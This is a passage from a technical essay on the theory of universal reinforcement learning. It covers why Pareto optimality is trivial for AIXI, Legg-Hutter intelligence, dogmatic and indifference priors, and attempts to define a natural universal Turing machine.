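A small change closes this gap. Let the environment also pay 0 forever as soon as the agent departs from the actions in h′. In the example, a first press on the right now leads to hell, so π reaches heaven with probability one half and σ never does. In general, the two policies agree after every shorter history that they can produce, so they have the same probability q of following h′ to its end and the same expected reward before step k. The difference is then exactly

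V(π, μ) − V(σ, μ) = q × (π(a | h′) − σ(a | h′)) × Γ(k)/Γ(1)

where π(a | h′) is the probability that π takes action a after h′. All three factors are positive. In the coin example with a discount factor of 0.9, the difference is 0.5 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.45.

### How rich the class has to be

The proof needs only some of the computable environments. For every finite history and every action a, the class must contain a "buddy" environment that replays the history's percepts to an agent that follows the history's actions, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent next takes a and 0 forever otherwise. Any two different rewards would work in place of 1 and 0. Adding other environments, even incomputable ones, doesn't change the result, since a dominating policy would still have to do at least as well as π in every buddy environment.

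Each buddy is very simple. Leike and Hutter point out that it is a partially observable Markov decision process with finitely many states. In such a process, the next state and percept depend only on the current state and action, but the agent sees only the percept. For a parting at step k, the buddy needs k states to count the steps, plus one for heaven and one for hell, so a parting at step 3 takes five states. The state has to be hidden because the last percept and action do not determine the reward, so the environment is not an ordinary Markov decision process. In the always-left example, the agent sees a 0 and presses left at both step 2 and step 3, but receives 0 at step 2 and 1 at step 3.

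The result does not depend on permanent consequences such as heaven and hell, which only simplify the arithmetic. Suppose the environment gives reward 1 at step k for π's action, 0 for any other action, and 0 at every later step. The rival policy still loses one step's reward. If the policies first differ at step 3 and the discount factor is 0.9, the loss is 0.081. Pareto optimality therefore remains trivial even if the class is restricted to environments without traps, as long as rewards may still depend on the whole history. The dogmatic prior, by contrast, does depend on a lasting loss.

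The same reasoning applies to sequence prediction, even though the agent's guesses have no effect on later bits. Here the class contains all computable binary sequences, and each correct guess earns a reward of 1. Suppose a predictor π and a rival first guess differently at step 3. One sequence in the class starts with the two bits they have seen, follows π's own guesses up to step 30 and consists of zeros from then on. This sequence is computable because a finite list describes it. On it, the rival loses 0.081 at step 3 and can regain at most 0.9^30, or 0.042, after step 30, so the rival does not dominate π. A rule that always guesses 1 is therefore Pareto optimal in this class, just like Solomonoff's predictor.

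The theorem does not apply to the class of L and R because in neither environment is it right to wait or to persist with a button that has paid nothing. If we add an environment that pays 1 forever when the first action is to wait and 0 forever otherwise, the policy of waiting and then trying left becomes Pareto optimal.

Even where Pareto optimality excludes some policies, it may be a weak requirement. The class of all two-armed bandits in which each arm pays a fixed reward between 0 and 1 contains no hell and no buddies. In this class, a policy that tries both arms and then settles on the worse one is not Pareto optimal. But a policy that pulls the left arm first, stays with it forever if it pays anything, and otherwise switches is Pareto optimal, even though it may never check whether the right arm pays more. If the left arm pays 0.3, for example, a rival that pulls the right arm even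 once loses 0.3 at that step in the bandit where the right arm pays nothing, so the rival cannot dominate.

### Admissibility in statistics

Pareto optimality is nearly identical to what statisticians call admissibility. An estimator is a rule that turns data into a guess about an unknown quantity, and its risk is the expected error for each possible true value of that quantity. An estimator is admissible if no other estimator has a risk at least as low for every true value and lower for at least one.

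Solari's lecture slides, *James-Stein estimation*, give the example of an estimator that ignores the data and always answers 37. The task is to estimate the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1 from one observation, and the error is the squared distance from the truth. If the true mean is 0, the fixed answer has a risk of 37², or 1,369, while reporting the observation has a risk of 1. The fixed answer is still admissible. A true mean of 37 corresponds to the buddy environment. The fixed answer has a risk of 0 there, so a dominating estimator would also have to answer 37 with probability 1. But a normal observation can fall anywhere on the line, whatever the mean, so that estimator would answer 37 with probability 1 for every other mean too, and its risk would always equal that of the fixed answer.

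The dogmatic prior also has a parallel in statistics, where a Bayesian who is certain that the mean is 37 will always answer 37. But if the Bayesian gives other means even a little weight, enough observations will correct the answer, as they do for Solomonoff's predictor.

Admissibility does exclude something in statistics, and what it excludes came as a surprise. Suppose there are p unknown means, with one observation for each, and the error is the sum of the squared errors. The obvious estimator reports the observations unchanged and has a risk of p. James and Stein showed in 1961 that for three or more means another estimator has a lower risk, whatever the true values are. It multiplies all the observations by

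1 − (p − 2)/S

where S is the sum of their squares. In a simulation with five means and 10,000 repetitions, Solari found an average error of 5.00 for the obvious estimator and 3.65 for James and Stein's. A version that never lets the factor fall below 0 dominates James and Stein's estimator in turn, and even that version is inadmissible.

An estimator that always gives 37 for all three means is still admissible, by the same proof. Admissibility therefore rules out a sensible estimator but not an absurd one. It can rule out estimators only because the class of possible worlds is narrow. Three numbers describe each world completely, and shrinking the observations slightly doesn't increase the expected error in any of them. In the class of all computable environments, for any policy and any departure from it, there is an environment where the departure earns less reward.

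### No free lunch

The theorem also resembles the no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s. David Wolpert proved that every learning algorithm has the same expected error on inputs outside its training data when all possible target functions are weighted equally. He and William Macready then proved a similar result for search algorithms: any two that never try the same point twice perform equally well on average over all objective functions on a finite set.

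For example, suppose all eight binary sequences of length three are equally likely. Of the two that start with 11, one ends in 1 and the other in 0. A rule that predicts the pattern will continue and a rule that predicts it will break are therefore each right half the time.

Wolpert proved that all algorithms tie on a particular average. Leike and Hutter proved, without using an average, that for any two policies whose values differ somewhere, each beats the other in at least one environment. This does not mean that the policies are equally good. By Hutter's argument, if all policies have the same average, then every policy is Pareto optimal, because a dominating policy would have a higher average. The converse is false, since under a universal prior the averages usually differ, and AIXI has the highest, although every policy is Pareto optimal in the same class.

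One can avoid the no-free-lunch result by rejecting equal weights, for example by giving simple functions more weight than complex ones. Equal weights are impossible for an infinite list of environments, because they cannot add up to 1. Changing the weights does not affect the Pareto optimality theorem, which does not use them. One can avoid that theorem only by using a smaller class that lacks some buddies, or by choosing another standard.

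### What the claim is worth for AIXI

Leike used the theorem to remove Pareto optimality from a list of eight candidate standards for general reinforcement learning. Some later descriptions of AIXI still include the property. *Quantum AIXI* (Perrier, 2025) calls the agent "Pareto-optimal and self-optimising" in Hutter's sense and does not mention the 2015 result. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) lists Pareto optimality among AIXI's good properties in an appendix, although it cites Leike and Hutter on bad priors.

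AIXI is Pareto optimal, as Perrier says, but in the class of all computable environments this gives no reason to prefer it to an agent that always presses the same button. Perrier also describes AIXI as self-optimising, which no policy is in that class. In a narrower class, Hutter's theorem does constrain how a Bayes-optimal agent behaves. With L and R, it guarantees that an agent with positive weight on both will neither wait nor keep pressing a button that has given no reward.

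Wyeth and Hutter write that objective guarantees are hard to prove for agents meant to succeed across a vast range of environments, because the usual simplifying assumptions are unavailable. Genewein and colleagues instead base AIXI's optimality on its weighted average reward.

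## Scoring policies by a weighted average over environments

When one compares policies environment by environment, a single contrived environment is enough to protect a bad policy. In an average, a loss in one environment matters only in proportion to its weight, and gains elsewhere can make up for it. Hutter's balanced Pareto optimality uses such an average. A policy π is balanced Pareto optimal for the weights w if, for every other policy σ,

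Σ w(ν) × (V(π, ν) − V(σ, ν)) ≥ 0

This standard does exclude policies, but the weights determine which ones. In the earlier example, only the left button gives reward in environment L, and only the right button does in R. With equal weights, trying left first and trying right first both average 0.95, and both are balanced Pareto optimal. If L has a weight of 0.9, trying left first averages 0.99 and trying right first averages 0.91, so only trying left first is balanced Pareto optimal. The weights also change how the other policies rank. Always pressing left scores far below waiting one step and then trying left under equal weights, but slightly above it when L has a weight of 0.9, at 0.9 against 0.891.

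### Legg-Hutter intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used the same kind of average to measure intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they describe intelligence informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, because they consider it intelligent to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. The intelligence of a policy, written Υ, is then

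Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν)

Legg and Hutter chose this average to favour general ability. They rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because Deep Blue can only play chess, which is a fairly complex environment and so gets little weight.

The original measure limits the total reward in each environment to 1 and does without discounting. Leike and Hutter use discounted values and allow any universal prior, which gives

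Υ(π, ξ) = Σ w(ν) × V(π, ν) = V(π, ξ)

A policy's intelligence is therefore the reward that a Bayesian with this prior, before the first action, expects it to earn. The sum in the definition of balanced Pareto optimality equals Υ(π, ξ) − Υ(σ, ξ), so a policy is balanced Pareto optimal exactly when no other policy has higher intelligence.

A policy with the highest score is Bayes-optimal at the start. Full Bayes optimality requires the highest value in the mixture after every history. If the discount weights never reach 0, a policy with the highest score can fall short of this only after histories that its own actions rule out. For example, if a policy always presses the left button first, its score does not depend on what it would do after pressing the right one first.

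AIXI therefore has the highest possible intelligence if the agent and the measure use the same prior. This is hardly independent evidence for AIXI, since Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an earlier ordering of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations.

### How close a computable policy can come

Every score lies strictly between 0 and 1, because the class contains one environment that always gives a reward of 1 and another that always gives 0, whatever the agent does. A policy that minimises expected reward under ξ has the lowest score. Leike and Hutter point out that scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high, since replacing each reward r with 1 − r turns a minimiser into a maximiser.

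Computable policies come arbitrarily close to any score that some policy attains. To approximate a deterministic policy, one can store its actions for the first k steps in a table and take one fixed action at every later step. As in the imitation result, the later steps hardly affect the score if k is large enough. This works even for AIXI, which no program can compute in full. But a table for 459 steps would need 2^459 − 1 entries even with two possible percepts, and the proof gives no method for finding the entries.

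The attainable scores can have a large gap between them. Leike and Hutter give the example of an environment ν in which the first action decides everything: action A leads to heaven and action B to hell. They mix it with any universal mixture ξ:

ξ′ = 0.999ν + 0.001ξ

This is still a universal mixture because every environment has a positive weight. A policy that begins with A scores more than 0.999, and one that begins with B scores less than 0.001. No deterministic policy scores in between, but a policy that tosses a fair coin to choose its first action scores about 0.5.

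Once a policy has chosen A, everything it does afterwards changes its score by less than 0.001. If A is "do nothing", a policy that does nothing forever is within 0.001 of the highest possible intelligence.

### Three corollaries about rigged scores

Leike and Hutter prove three corollaries about what happens when the agent's prior and the measure's prior differ.

**Some AIXI scores close to the minimum.** For any mixture ξ that defines the measure and any ε > 0, some computable policy π scores within ε/2 of the minimum, because computable policies approximate every attainable score. By the earlier result on imitation, there is also a dogmatic prior under which AIXI's value differs from π's by less than ε/2 in every environment, and so in ξ too. This AIXI therefore scores within ε of the minimum, although it would have the highest possible score if its own prior defined the measure. It acts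 almost exactly like an agent that tries to avoid reward, because it expects anything else to lead to hell.

**Any deterministic AIXI scores below ε on some measure.** Here the agent stays fixed and the measure changes. Let ν be an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. The new measure uses

ξ′ = (1 − ε)ν + εξ

AIXI receives no reward in ν, so it scores less than ε. Every policy that starts with a different action scores more than 1 − ε. With ε = 0.001, the gap between their scores is more than 0.998.

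In the comments on *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader infers from this corollary that AIXI fails even against a computable adversary that chooses the environment. This is correct, but the proof uses only the agent's first action, so the same adversary defeats every deterministic agent, not just AIXI. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between two actions does a little better, since it reaches heaven half the time whichever action the adversary punishes.

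**Any computable policy is nearly the most intelligent under some prior.** For any computable policy π and any ε > 0, there is a dogmatic prior, with mixture ξ′, under which AIXI's value is within ε of π's in every environment, including ξ′ itself. AIXI has the highest possible value in ξ′, so π scores within ε of the maximum. This holds even for the policy of doing nothing, since that policy is computable.

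The environment with heaven and hell gives a shorter proof that also covers incomputable deterministic policies. Suppose the first action of π leads to heaven, every other first action leads to hell, and this environment has a weight of 1 − ε. Then π scores more than 1 − ε, and no policy can score more than 1. But every other policy with the same first action scores about as high. The dogmatic prior has a stronger effect, because it makes AIXI itself behave like π.

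For an agent with a finite lifetime, the indifference prior removes the ranking altogether, since every policy then has the same score.

### Why the invariance theorem does not protect the score

Legg and Hutter knew that K depends on a reference machine, but they relied on the invariance theorem and expected its constant to be small for reasonable machines.

Adding a small constant to program lengths can greatly change a weighted average. Suppose the second machine needs at most ten more bits than the first for every environment. A predictor's error bound then rises by ten. But each environment's weight may fall by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, so a policy that scores 0.9 on the first machine is guaranteed a score of only about 0.0009 on the second. The example with the gap involves a change of this size, reducing the weight of ordinary environments to about a thousandth.

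Researchers had worried about the dependence on the machine before 2015. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which turned the measure into a practical test, calls it "perhaps the most worrying potential problem". *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds the objection that simple environments, those with a complexity of 100 bits or less, determine nearly all of an agent's score, even though almost all environments are more complex. It also argues that anyone is unlikely to prove much of interest about the measure, because a theorem would either depend on the particular choices in the definition or hold regardless of them and so surely be weak.

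### A relative theory of intelligence

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence that depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. They write that no nontrivial optimality result for AIXI remains that is independent of this choice, though they allow that it may still serve as a gold standard for AI.

One can reply that Bayesians only ever claimed optimality relative to a prior. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the Bayes-optimal agent with respect to a given prior. Some readers in the LessWrong discussion take the same view. One argues that an agent that fears hell is right to avoid it, and that any intelligent agent has to start from some prior and can run into the same problem.

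An example in *Universal Intelligence* supports this reading. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" The player receives each note only by saying yes. After a dozen rounds, saying yes is clearly the intelligent choice. But in the thirteenth round the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes, and a dim player who has missed the pattern may say no and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means taking the actions one would expect to succeed, whether or not they do.

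The example is persuasive because the player's expectation is based on twelve rounds of experience and an ordinary preference for simple patterns. A player who was sure from the start that "yes" meant death would refuse every note. Refusing would be just as consistent with that player's beliefs, but few people would call it intelligent without asking where the belief came from.

Legg and Hutter rejected a fixed discount factor because they wanted "a single definition of machine intelligence, not a range of definitions" that varies with a free parameter. The universal Turing machine is also a free parameter, and the corollaries show that changing it can reverse the ranking of agents. It is the parameter that remains in AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter call a "nearly parameter-free" description of general intelligence. Bayes optimality may be enough for an agent with given beliefs, but comparing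 the intelligence of two agents also requires a reason to use one prior for both.

Participants in the LessWrong discussion disagree about whether such a reason exists. One says that universality is not enough for a prior that guides decisions, and that we need to find the right prior. Another replies that no prior is correct in itself, and that a prior is better the more probability it assigns to the actual universe, or at least to one's observations of it.

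These two criteria give different results for a dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic mixture is only guaranteed to give the true environment at least 1/200 of its original weight. But as long as the agent follows π, the mixture gives the agent's observations 0.505 times their original probability, however long the history is, for a total loss of about one bit. An agent that checks its predictions against what it observed will therefore find almost nothing wrong with its prior.

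The prior and the agent's goals are partly interchangeable. The score depends only on the product of each environment's weight and the policy's value in it, so doubling an environment's weight and halving all its rewards leaves the score unchanged. We can therefore interpret a weight partly as how much an environment matters. On this interpretation, there could be a right prior for a particular person even if no single prior is right for everybody.

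Recent work on universal AI contains elements of both readings. Meulemans and colleagues describe AIXI as a theoretical gold standard because its environment class is so general, but add that a bad universal prior can keep it from ever learning to act optimally. *From AGI to ASI*, the 2026 report by Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, limits its optimality claim for AIXI to expected reward "under this prior".

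The report addresses the dependence on the prior only briefly. It describes the universal prior as motivated from first principles and not arbitrary. Where the choice of universal Turing machine matters in practice, it suggests that training on as much data from interesting sources as possible might help. Its overview of universal AI does not discuss dogmatic priors or the 2015 corollaries. More data would help against a dogmatic prior only if the data showed what happens when the agent departs from the policy that the prior favours.

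Genewein and colleagues also write that AIXI is guaranteed to eventually outperform more specialised algorithms as the set of test tasks broadens towards the full Legg-Hutter measure. This guarantee requires the agent's prior to match the test's weights. Otherwise the first corollary applies, and an AIXI with a different universal prior may score close to the minimum on the full measure.

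## Whether a natural choice of universal machine rules out bad priors

A common reply to the dogmatic prior is that it is contrived to prove a theorem, and that AIXI might behave well with a sensible universal machine. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, and suggest that the examples can guide the search for a natural one. But the reply works only if someone can define what makes a machine natural, preferably without first deciding which environments are plausible, since the prior is supposed to specify that.

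### How a machine encodes a prior

If coin flips generate the program, a given n-bit program has probability 2^(−n). Whoever designs the machine decides which programs are short, and so chooses the prior.

*Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) gives an extreme example. A million coin tosses produce a string of a million bits. On an ordinary machine, the shortest program that prints this string almost certainly has about a million bits, because it has to contain the string. A second machine prints the string if its program is a single 0. If the program starts with a 1, the machine runs the remaining bits as the ordinary machine would. The second machine is still universal, but it prints the string with a probability of more than one half, compared with about 2^(−1,000,000) on the ordinary machine.

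The same trick produces a dogmatic machine, which reads seven bits before the program proper. If all seven are 1, it runs the program normally. For any of the other 127 patterns, it runs the program normally until the agent departs from π, then gives reward 0 forever. The ordinary mixture therefore has weight 1/128, and the copy that punishes leaving π has weight 127/128. The expected value of leaving π is at most 1/128, or about 0.0078, so the agent follows π as long as it expects more than that from doing so.

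One can compare two machines by the length of the interpreter, or compiler, that each needs to run the other's programs. Müller's strange machine has a one-bit compiler for ordinary programs, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to run the strange machine's programs. The dogmatic machine has a seven-bit compiler for ordinary programs. If a machine can run ordinary programs with c extra bits, every environment keeps at least 2^(−c) of the weight it has under the ordinary machine.

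### The indifference prior

The indifference prior makes all policies equally good for an agent that lives for m steps, because m extra random bits determine which of the agent's actions the machine reverses. The machine does this by taking the exclusive or (xor) of the bits and the actions.

Suppose the agent lives for two steps and a program gives a reward only for pressing left twice. The two extra bits form one of four equally likely patterns. Whichever buttons the agent presses, exactly one pattern turns its presses into two left presses, so every policy has a one in four chance of the reward. The agent may learn the first extra bit from the first percept, but this doesn't help at the second step, because the second bit is independent of the first.

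The same reasoning covers every program and every m. If e is a series of m percepts, the new mixture gives it the probability

2^(−m) × Σ ξ(e | s)

where the sum runs over all 2^m possible series s of m actions. The agent's own actions do not appear in the formula. With more than two actions, one can number them and replace xor with addition that wraps around at the end.

Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because it has no program of m bits or fewer. It also has to match the agent's lifetime. If the lifetime grows from 1,000 to 1,001 steps and the machine stays the same, the last action reaches the program unscrambled and the agent can have a preference about it. A predictor has a similar problem on such a machine. Solomonoff's predictor makes at most as many errors as the shortest program has bits, so if every program is longer than m bits, this bound allows an error at each of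 the first m steps. The indifference prior is therefore weaker evidence than the dogmatic prior that agents face a special difficulty, because the dogmatic prior leaves prediction almost intact.

### The Gödel prior

A third construction targets AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI that Hutter designed. AIXItl considers programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps before every action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the value it will achieve. Since these estimates could be too high, AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a certain length in a formal system, such as Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers), and keeps only the programs it finds proven never to overstate their value. It then always takes the action of the program with the highest estimate.

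The Gödel prior ensures that AIXItl keeps no program. Its machine works like an ordinary one, except that at step k it first spends k steps searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. If it finds one, it outputs a promised value of 2, which is impossible because no value exceeds 1.

If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the machine does what the ordinary machine does. But a proof that some program never overstates its value would prove that the search never succeeds, and hence that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Peano arithmetic therefore cannot prove of any program that it never overstates its value, so AIXItl has no programs to choose from, however large its limits are.

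AIXI behaves the same on both machines, because each environment has the same weight on both. The Gödel prior is an ordinary prior with an awkward description. AIXItl could verify programs again if it used a stronger system that proves the consistency of Peano arithmetic, but one could then build a new machine against that system. Other computable approximations of AIXI do not rely on proofs, so this problem concerns AIXItl's design more than Bayesian agents in general.

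### What a limit on compiler length excludes

In his 2005 book, Hutter considers requiring the chosen machine to have a short compiler on some reference machine. One could also require the reference machine to have a short compiler on the chosen machine. The table gives upper bounds for the three bad machines, where U is the ordinary reference machine and K(x) is the length of the shortest program for x on U.

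| Bad machine | Extra bits to run U's programs on it | Extra bits to run its programs on U |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | m | K(U) + K(m) + a constant |
| Dogmatic | −log2(ε), rounded up | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant |
| Gödel | 0 | K(U) + K(Peano arithmetic) + a constant |

A limit of 100 bits in the middle column would exclude the indifference prior for agents that live much longer than 100 steps, but it would have little effect on dogmatic priors. A threshold of ε = 0.01 requires 7 bits. The threshold of 2 × 10^(−7), which was small enough to keep the agent on the safe arm of the bandit forever, requires 23 bits.

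In that bandit, when the untried arm was equally likely to pay 0.9 or 0.1, a probability of one half for hell was enough to keep the agent on the safe arm. A machine needs only one extra bit to produce that probability.

The right-hand column depends on how complicated the dogma is. To imitate the dogmatic machine, U needs a description of itself, of the policy and of the threshold. The policies of doing nothing and of always pressing left both have very short descriptions. The threshold's description can be short too, since specifying 2^(−23) only requires the number 23.

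Nearly all dogmatic machines for complicated policies fail the test. The table doesn't prove this, because it contains only upper bounds, but a counting argument does. Suppose we accept only machines whose programs U can run with at most 100 extra bits. There are fewer than 2^101 compilers of at most 100 bits, so fewer than 2^101 machines pass. Each machine can make at most one policy the only optimal one. An agent with two buttons has 2^1000 possible series of presses over 1,000 steps, so fewer than one in 2^899 of these series can be the dogma of an accepted machine.

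A designer who sets such limits can therefore be fairly confident that AIXI will not stick to an arbitrary thousand-step routine, though it may still stick to doing nothing.

The test is also symmetric if the limits are the same in both directions, so if the dogmatic machine is acceptable by the standards of the ordinary one, the ordinary machine is acceptable by the standards of the dogmatic one. Somebody who started with the dogmatic machine as the reference could not learn from compiler lengths which of the two to use. Leike and Hutter likewise conclude that the requirement only moves the choice to the reference machine.

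### Balancing hell with heaven

A better argument that a natural machine would avoid dogma is that, if the machine makes no special provision for hell, "a departure leads to reward 0 forever" and "a departure leads to reward 1 forever" should take programs of nearly the same length. The prior would then give them similar weight, and the possible loss from leaving π would roughly offset the possible gain. But the lengths have to match closely, because a difference of seven bits changes the relative weight by a factor of 128.

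One can impose the balance directly with a symmetric prior, which gives every environment the same weight as its mirror image, where each reward r becomes 1 − r. Leike and Hutter, following Legg and Veness, mention such a prior as a natural way to give a policy that acts at random an intelligence of one half.

A symmetric prior can still be dogmatic. Given a symmetric mixture, one can build an environment that behaves like the mixture while the agent follows π. If the agent departs from π, every later reward is 0 if its first reward was below one half, 1 if it was above one half, and one half if it was exactly one half or the agent departed at the first step. Swapping each reward r for 1 − r leaves this environment unchanged, so the prior stays symmetric however much extra weight the environment gets. With enough of it, an agent that begins with a safe arm giving reward 0.3 will expect hell,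 meaning reward 0 forever, if it leaves π at the second step or later.

### Müller's random walk over machines

Müller tried to do without a reference machine. He proposed that unnatural machines are hard to emulate, and that one can measure this difficulty by comparing all universal machines with each other.

He imagined a random walk among universal machines. Once a machine has read one bit of its program, it behaves like some other machine from then on, so each bit moves the walk to a new machine. Coin tosses choose the bits, except where only one of the two bits leads to a universal machine. From the strange machine that prints the random string, a single 1 leads to the ordinary machine. Returning takes about a million bits, all of which have to be right, so we would expect the walk to spend far more time at the ordinary machine.

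If the walk had a stationary distribution, meaning fixed long-run shares of time at each machine, those shares could serve as weights for averaging the priors of all the machines. The result would not depend on anyone's choice of machine.

Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists. He constructed an endless chain of universal machines, M1, M2, M3 and so on. From the i-th machine, the walk reads i bits. It escapes to an ordinary machine if all of them are 0, and otherwise continues to the next machine in the chain. The chance of escape is 1/2 at M1, 1/4 at M2 and 1/8 at M3, so the probability of never escaping is

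1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × … ≈ 0.289

Each time the walk reaches M1, it has more than a one in four chance of moving along the chain forever. In the long run, the share of time it spends at any particular machine is zero. Müller compares the construction to a computer virus, because each machine in the chain mostly emulates a slightly modified copy of itself.

Some smaller sets of machines do have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, every machine in the set resets to one particular machine whenever a certain word appears in the program. If the word has 10 bits, that machine has a long-run share of at least 1/1,024. But somebody has to choose the word and the machine, so the stationary distribution still depends on a choice of reference machine.

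Müller also gives a general reason to expect every attempt of this kind to fail. Applying a computable one-to-one renaming of outputs to all machines leaves the compiler lengths between them unchanged, so nothing about emulation can distinguish a machine from its renamed version. Müller considers this the main conclusion of his work.

His machines only print strings, but the argument extends to machines that respond to actions. The renaming can swap each reward r with 1 − r after the agent first departs from π, and change nothing else. This turns a machine on which leaving π probably leads to heaven into one on which it probably leads to hell, and the compiler lengths stay the same. I think rewards are more than names, since the agent wants them, but a criterion that uses this fact has to specify how rewards normally depend on actions, which is already an assumption about the environment.

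### Agreement in the long run

Philosophers have also discussed how prediction depends on the choice of machine. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, contrasts "natural" machines with "gruesome" ones. An endless string of zeros is simpler than ten zeros followed by ones on a natural machine, but more complex on a gruesome one. "Gruesome" refers to Nelson Goodman's made-up colour grue, which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed, so every emerald anyone has seen is both green and grue.

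A predictor that expects ones after ten zeros has to revise its forecast if the eleventh bit is another zero. A dogmatic prior resembles the gruesome hypothesis in that rewards are normal up to some point and then change. But they change only when the agent departs from π, so an agent that always follows π never tests the forecast.

Solomonoff prediction has two standard defences. One is that the choice of machine doesn't matter much, because all the resulting priors almost surely converge as data accumulate. The other is that, although these priors are incomputable, they have computable approximations. Neth argues that the two defences conflict, because the approximations need not converge.

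The argument uses a construction by Hilary Putnam. For any computable prior, it builds a sequence by always choosing the next bit that is less likely under the prior, or either bit if they are equally likely. The prior gives the first n bits a probability of at most 2^(−n), so it gives the whole sequence probability 0, even though a program can generate it. Different computable priors can rule out different sequences in this way. If one prior gives positive probability to an event that has probability 0 under another, it also gives positive probability to the two priors approaching complete disagreement as they are updated on the same evidence.

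One could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences. Neth replies that this would require assuming more about the world than that it is computable, and that Solomonoff prediction was meant to avoid such assumptions.

For agents, the defence from convergence fails even without approximations, because an ordinary prior and a dogmatic one never converge in their predictions about what would happen if the agent deviated from π. Neth finds it plausible that a physical system can only act on a computable prior. If so, anyone who builds a Bayesian agent has to choose an approximation as well as a universal machine, and more data won't necessarily make up for either choice.

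### Claims that hold on every machine

*Realism about the external world* deals with the problem by restricting what counts as a prediction. It fixes a universal machine but accepts only statistical claims that would be true on any other, which are mainly claims about long strings. There is no sharp line between long and short strings, and the paper compares this to physics, where calculations often require some quantity to be "small" without defining small.

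The policy makes sense for prediction because two universal priors differ by at most a constant factor on every string. The paper contrasts this with a fair coin and one that is almost fair. If the second coin lands heads with probability 0.51, it is about 400 million times as likely as the fair coin to land heads 1,000 times in a row, and this factor grows with each further head. The dogmatic machine above, by contrast, gives every history, however long, at least 1/128 of its ordinary probability.

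A decision depends directly on that constant factor, and a weight of 127/128 on hell can determine the decision at every step, however long the history is.

If we apply the same rule to AIXI, we can say very little about what it does. When the agent has a finite lifetime, each deterministic policy is the only optimal one on some universal machine, so a claim about AIXI's actions holds on every machine only if it holds for all deterministic policies. On-policy convergence still holds on every machine, because its proof only requires the prior to give the true environment positive weight.

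### Averaging over all machines

Instead of choosing one machine, one might give every universal machine some weight and average their priors. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* studies this idea for prediction and proves that every such average is itself a universal prior, and that every universal prior is such an average for some choice of weights. Averaging therefore yields the same set of priors, and one has to choose weights instead of a machine.

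For example, a mixture could give weight 0.99 to the dogmatic machine with the seven-bit compiler and spread the remaining 0.01 over all other machines. Before its first action, the agent would expect a value of at most 0.99 × 1/128 + 0.01, or about 0.018, from deviating from π, so it would still be dogmatic about any policy π from which it expects more than that.

The paper describes its theorem as a partial answer to Hutter's 2009 question of what a natural machine is. If some class of machines has especially good properties for induction, that class must not allow arbitrary weights over all universal machines, because it would then produce every universal prior. The theorem doesn't determine which weights to exclude.

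The averaged predictor can, however, learn from a collection of separate sequences. Each machine predicts every sequence from scratch, and machines that predict well gain weight. The paper does not consider actions, but if we replace the sequences with records of agents acting in an environment, the same formula shows what kind of data would lower a dogmatic machine's weight.

Records of agents that followed π have the same probability on the dogmatic machine as on the ordinary one, so they don't change the odds between the two. But a record of an agent leaving π and still receiving rewards has probability 0 in the hellish copy, so its probability on the dogmatic machine is only 1/128 of its probability on the ordinary one. Two such records reduce the odds by a factor of 16,384, which would turn odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the dogmatic machine into about 165 to 1 against it.

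### Replacing simplicity

*The Wrong Razor* (2026) proposes giving up simplicity as the standard for agents. It starts from a theorem that, for any finite class of hypotheses, every prior giving each hypothesis a positive weight is within a factor of two of a simplicity prior for some code.

The usual way to construct such a code gives a hypothesis with weight w a codeword of −log2(w) bits, rounded up. Suppose "leaving π leads to hell" has weight 0.99 and "leaving π is harmless" has weight 0.01. The first hypothesis gets a 1-bit codeword and the second gets a 7-bit codeword. The dogma's codeword is six bits shorter, so a preference for simple hypotheses supports the dogma. AIXI's class of environments is infinite, so the theorem does not apply to it directly, but the dogmatic machine has much the same effect there.

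The paper would replace simplicity with what it calls weakness. The weakness of a policy's constraints is the number of further commitments that remain compatible with them, given the agent's body and situation. Among the descriptions that have been correct so far, an agent should prefer the weakest rather than the shortest. If experience has shown only that the third of several buttons is bad, then "press anything except the third button" is weaker than "always press the first", because it is compatible with more of what the agent may later have to do. Unlike program length, weakness does not depend on how the descriptions are encoded.

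The proof that this choice is Bayes-optimal assumes that the requirements the agent has not yet met are exchangeable, roughly meaning that none of them is special in advance. A dogmatic prior violates this assumption because it singles out departures from one policy. *The Wrong Razor* avoids dependence on a code by making an assumption about future requirements, and an agent that starts with a dogmatic prior has no evidence against its own view of them.

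## Which agents learn to act optimally whatever their prior

Nobody has found a way to single out a good universal machine, but one can look instead for agents that eventually act well under every prior. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was such an agent, at least on average over its lifetime, according to Lattimore and Hutter (*Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, 2011). Orseau (*Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, 2010) proved that it is not. His result covers every Bayes-optimal agent whose prior gives positive weight to all computable environments.

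### Why a Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring

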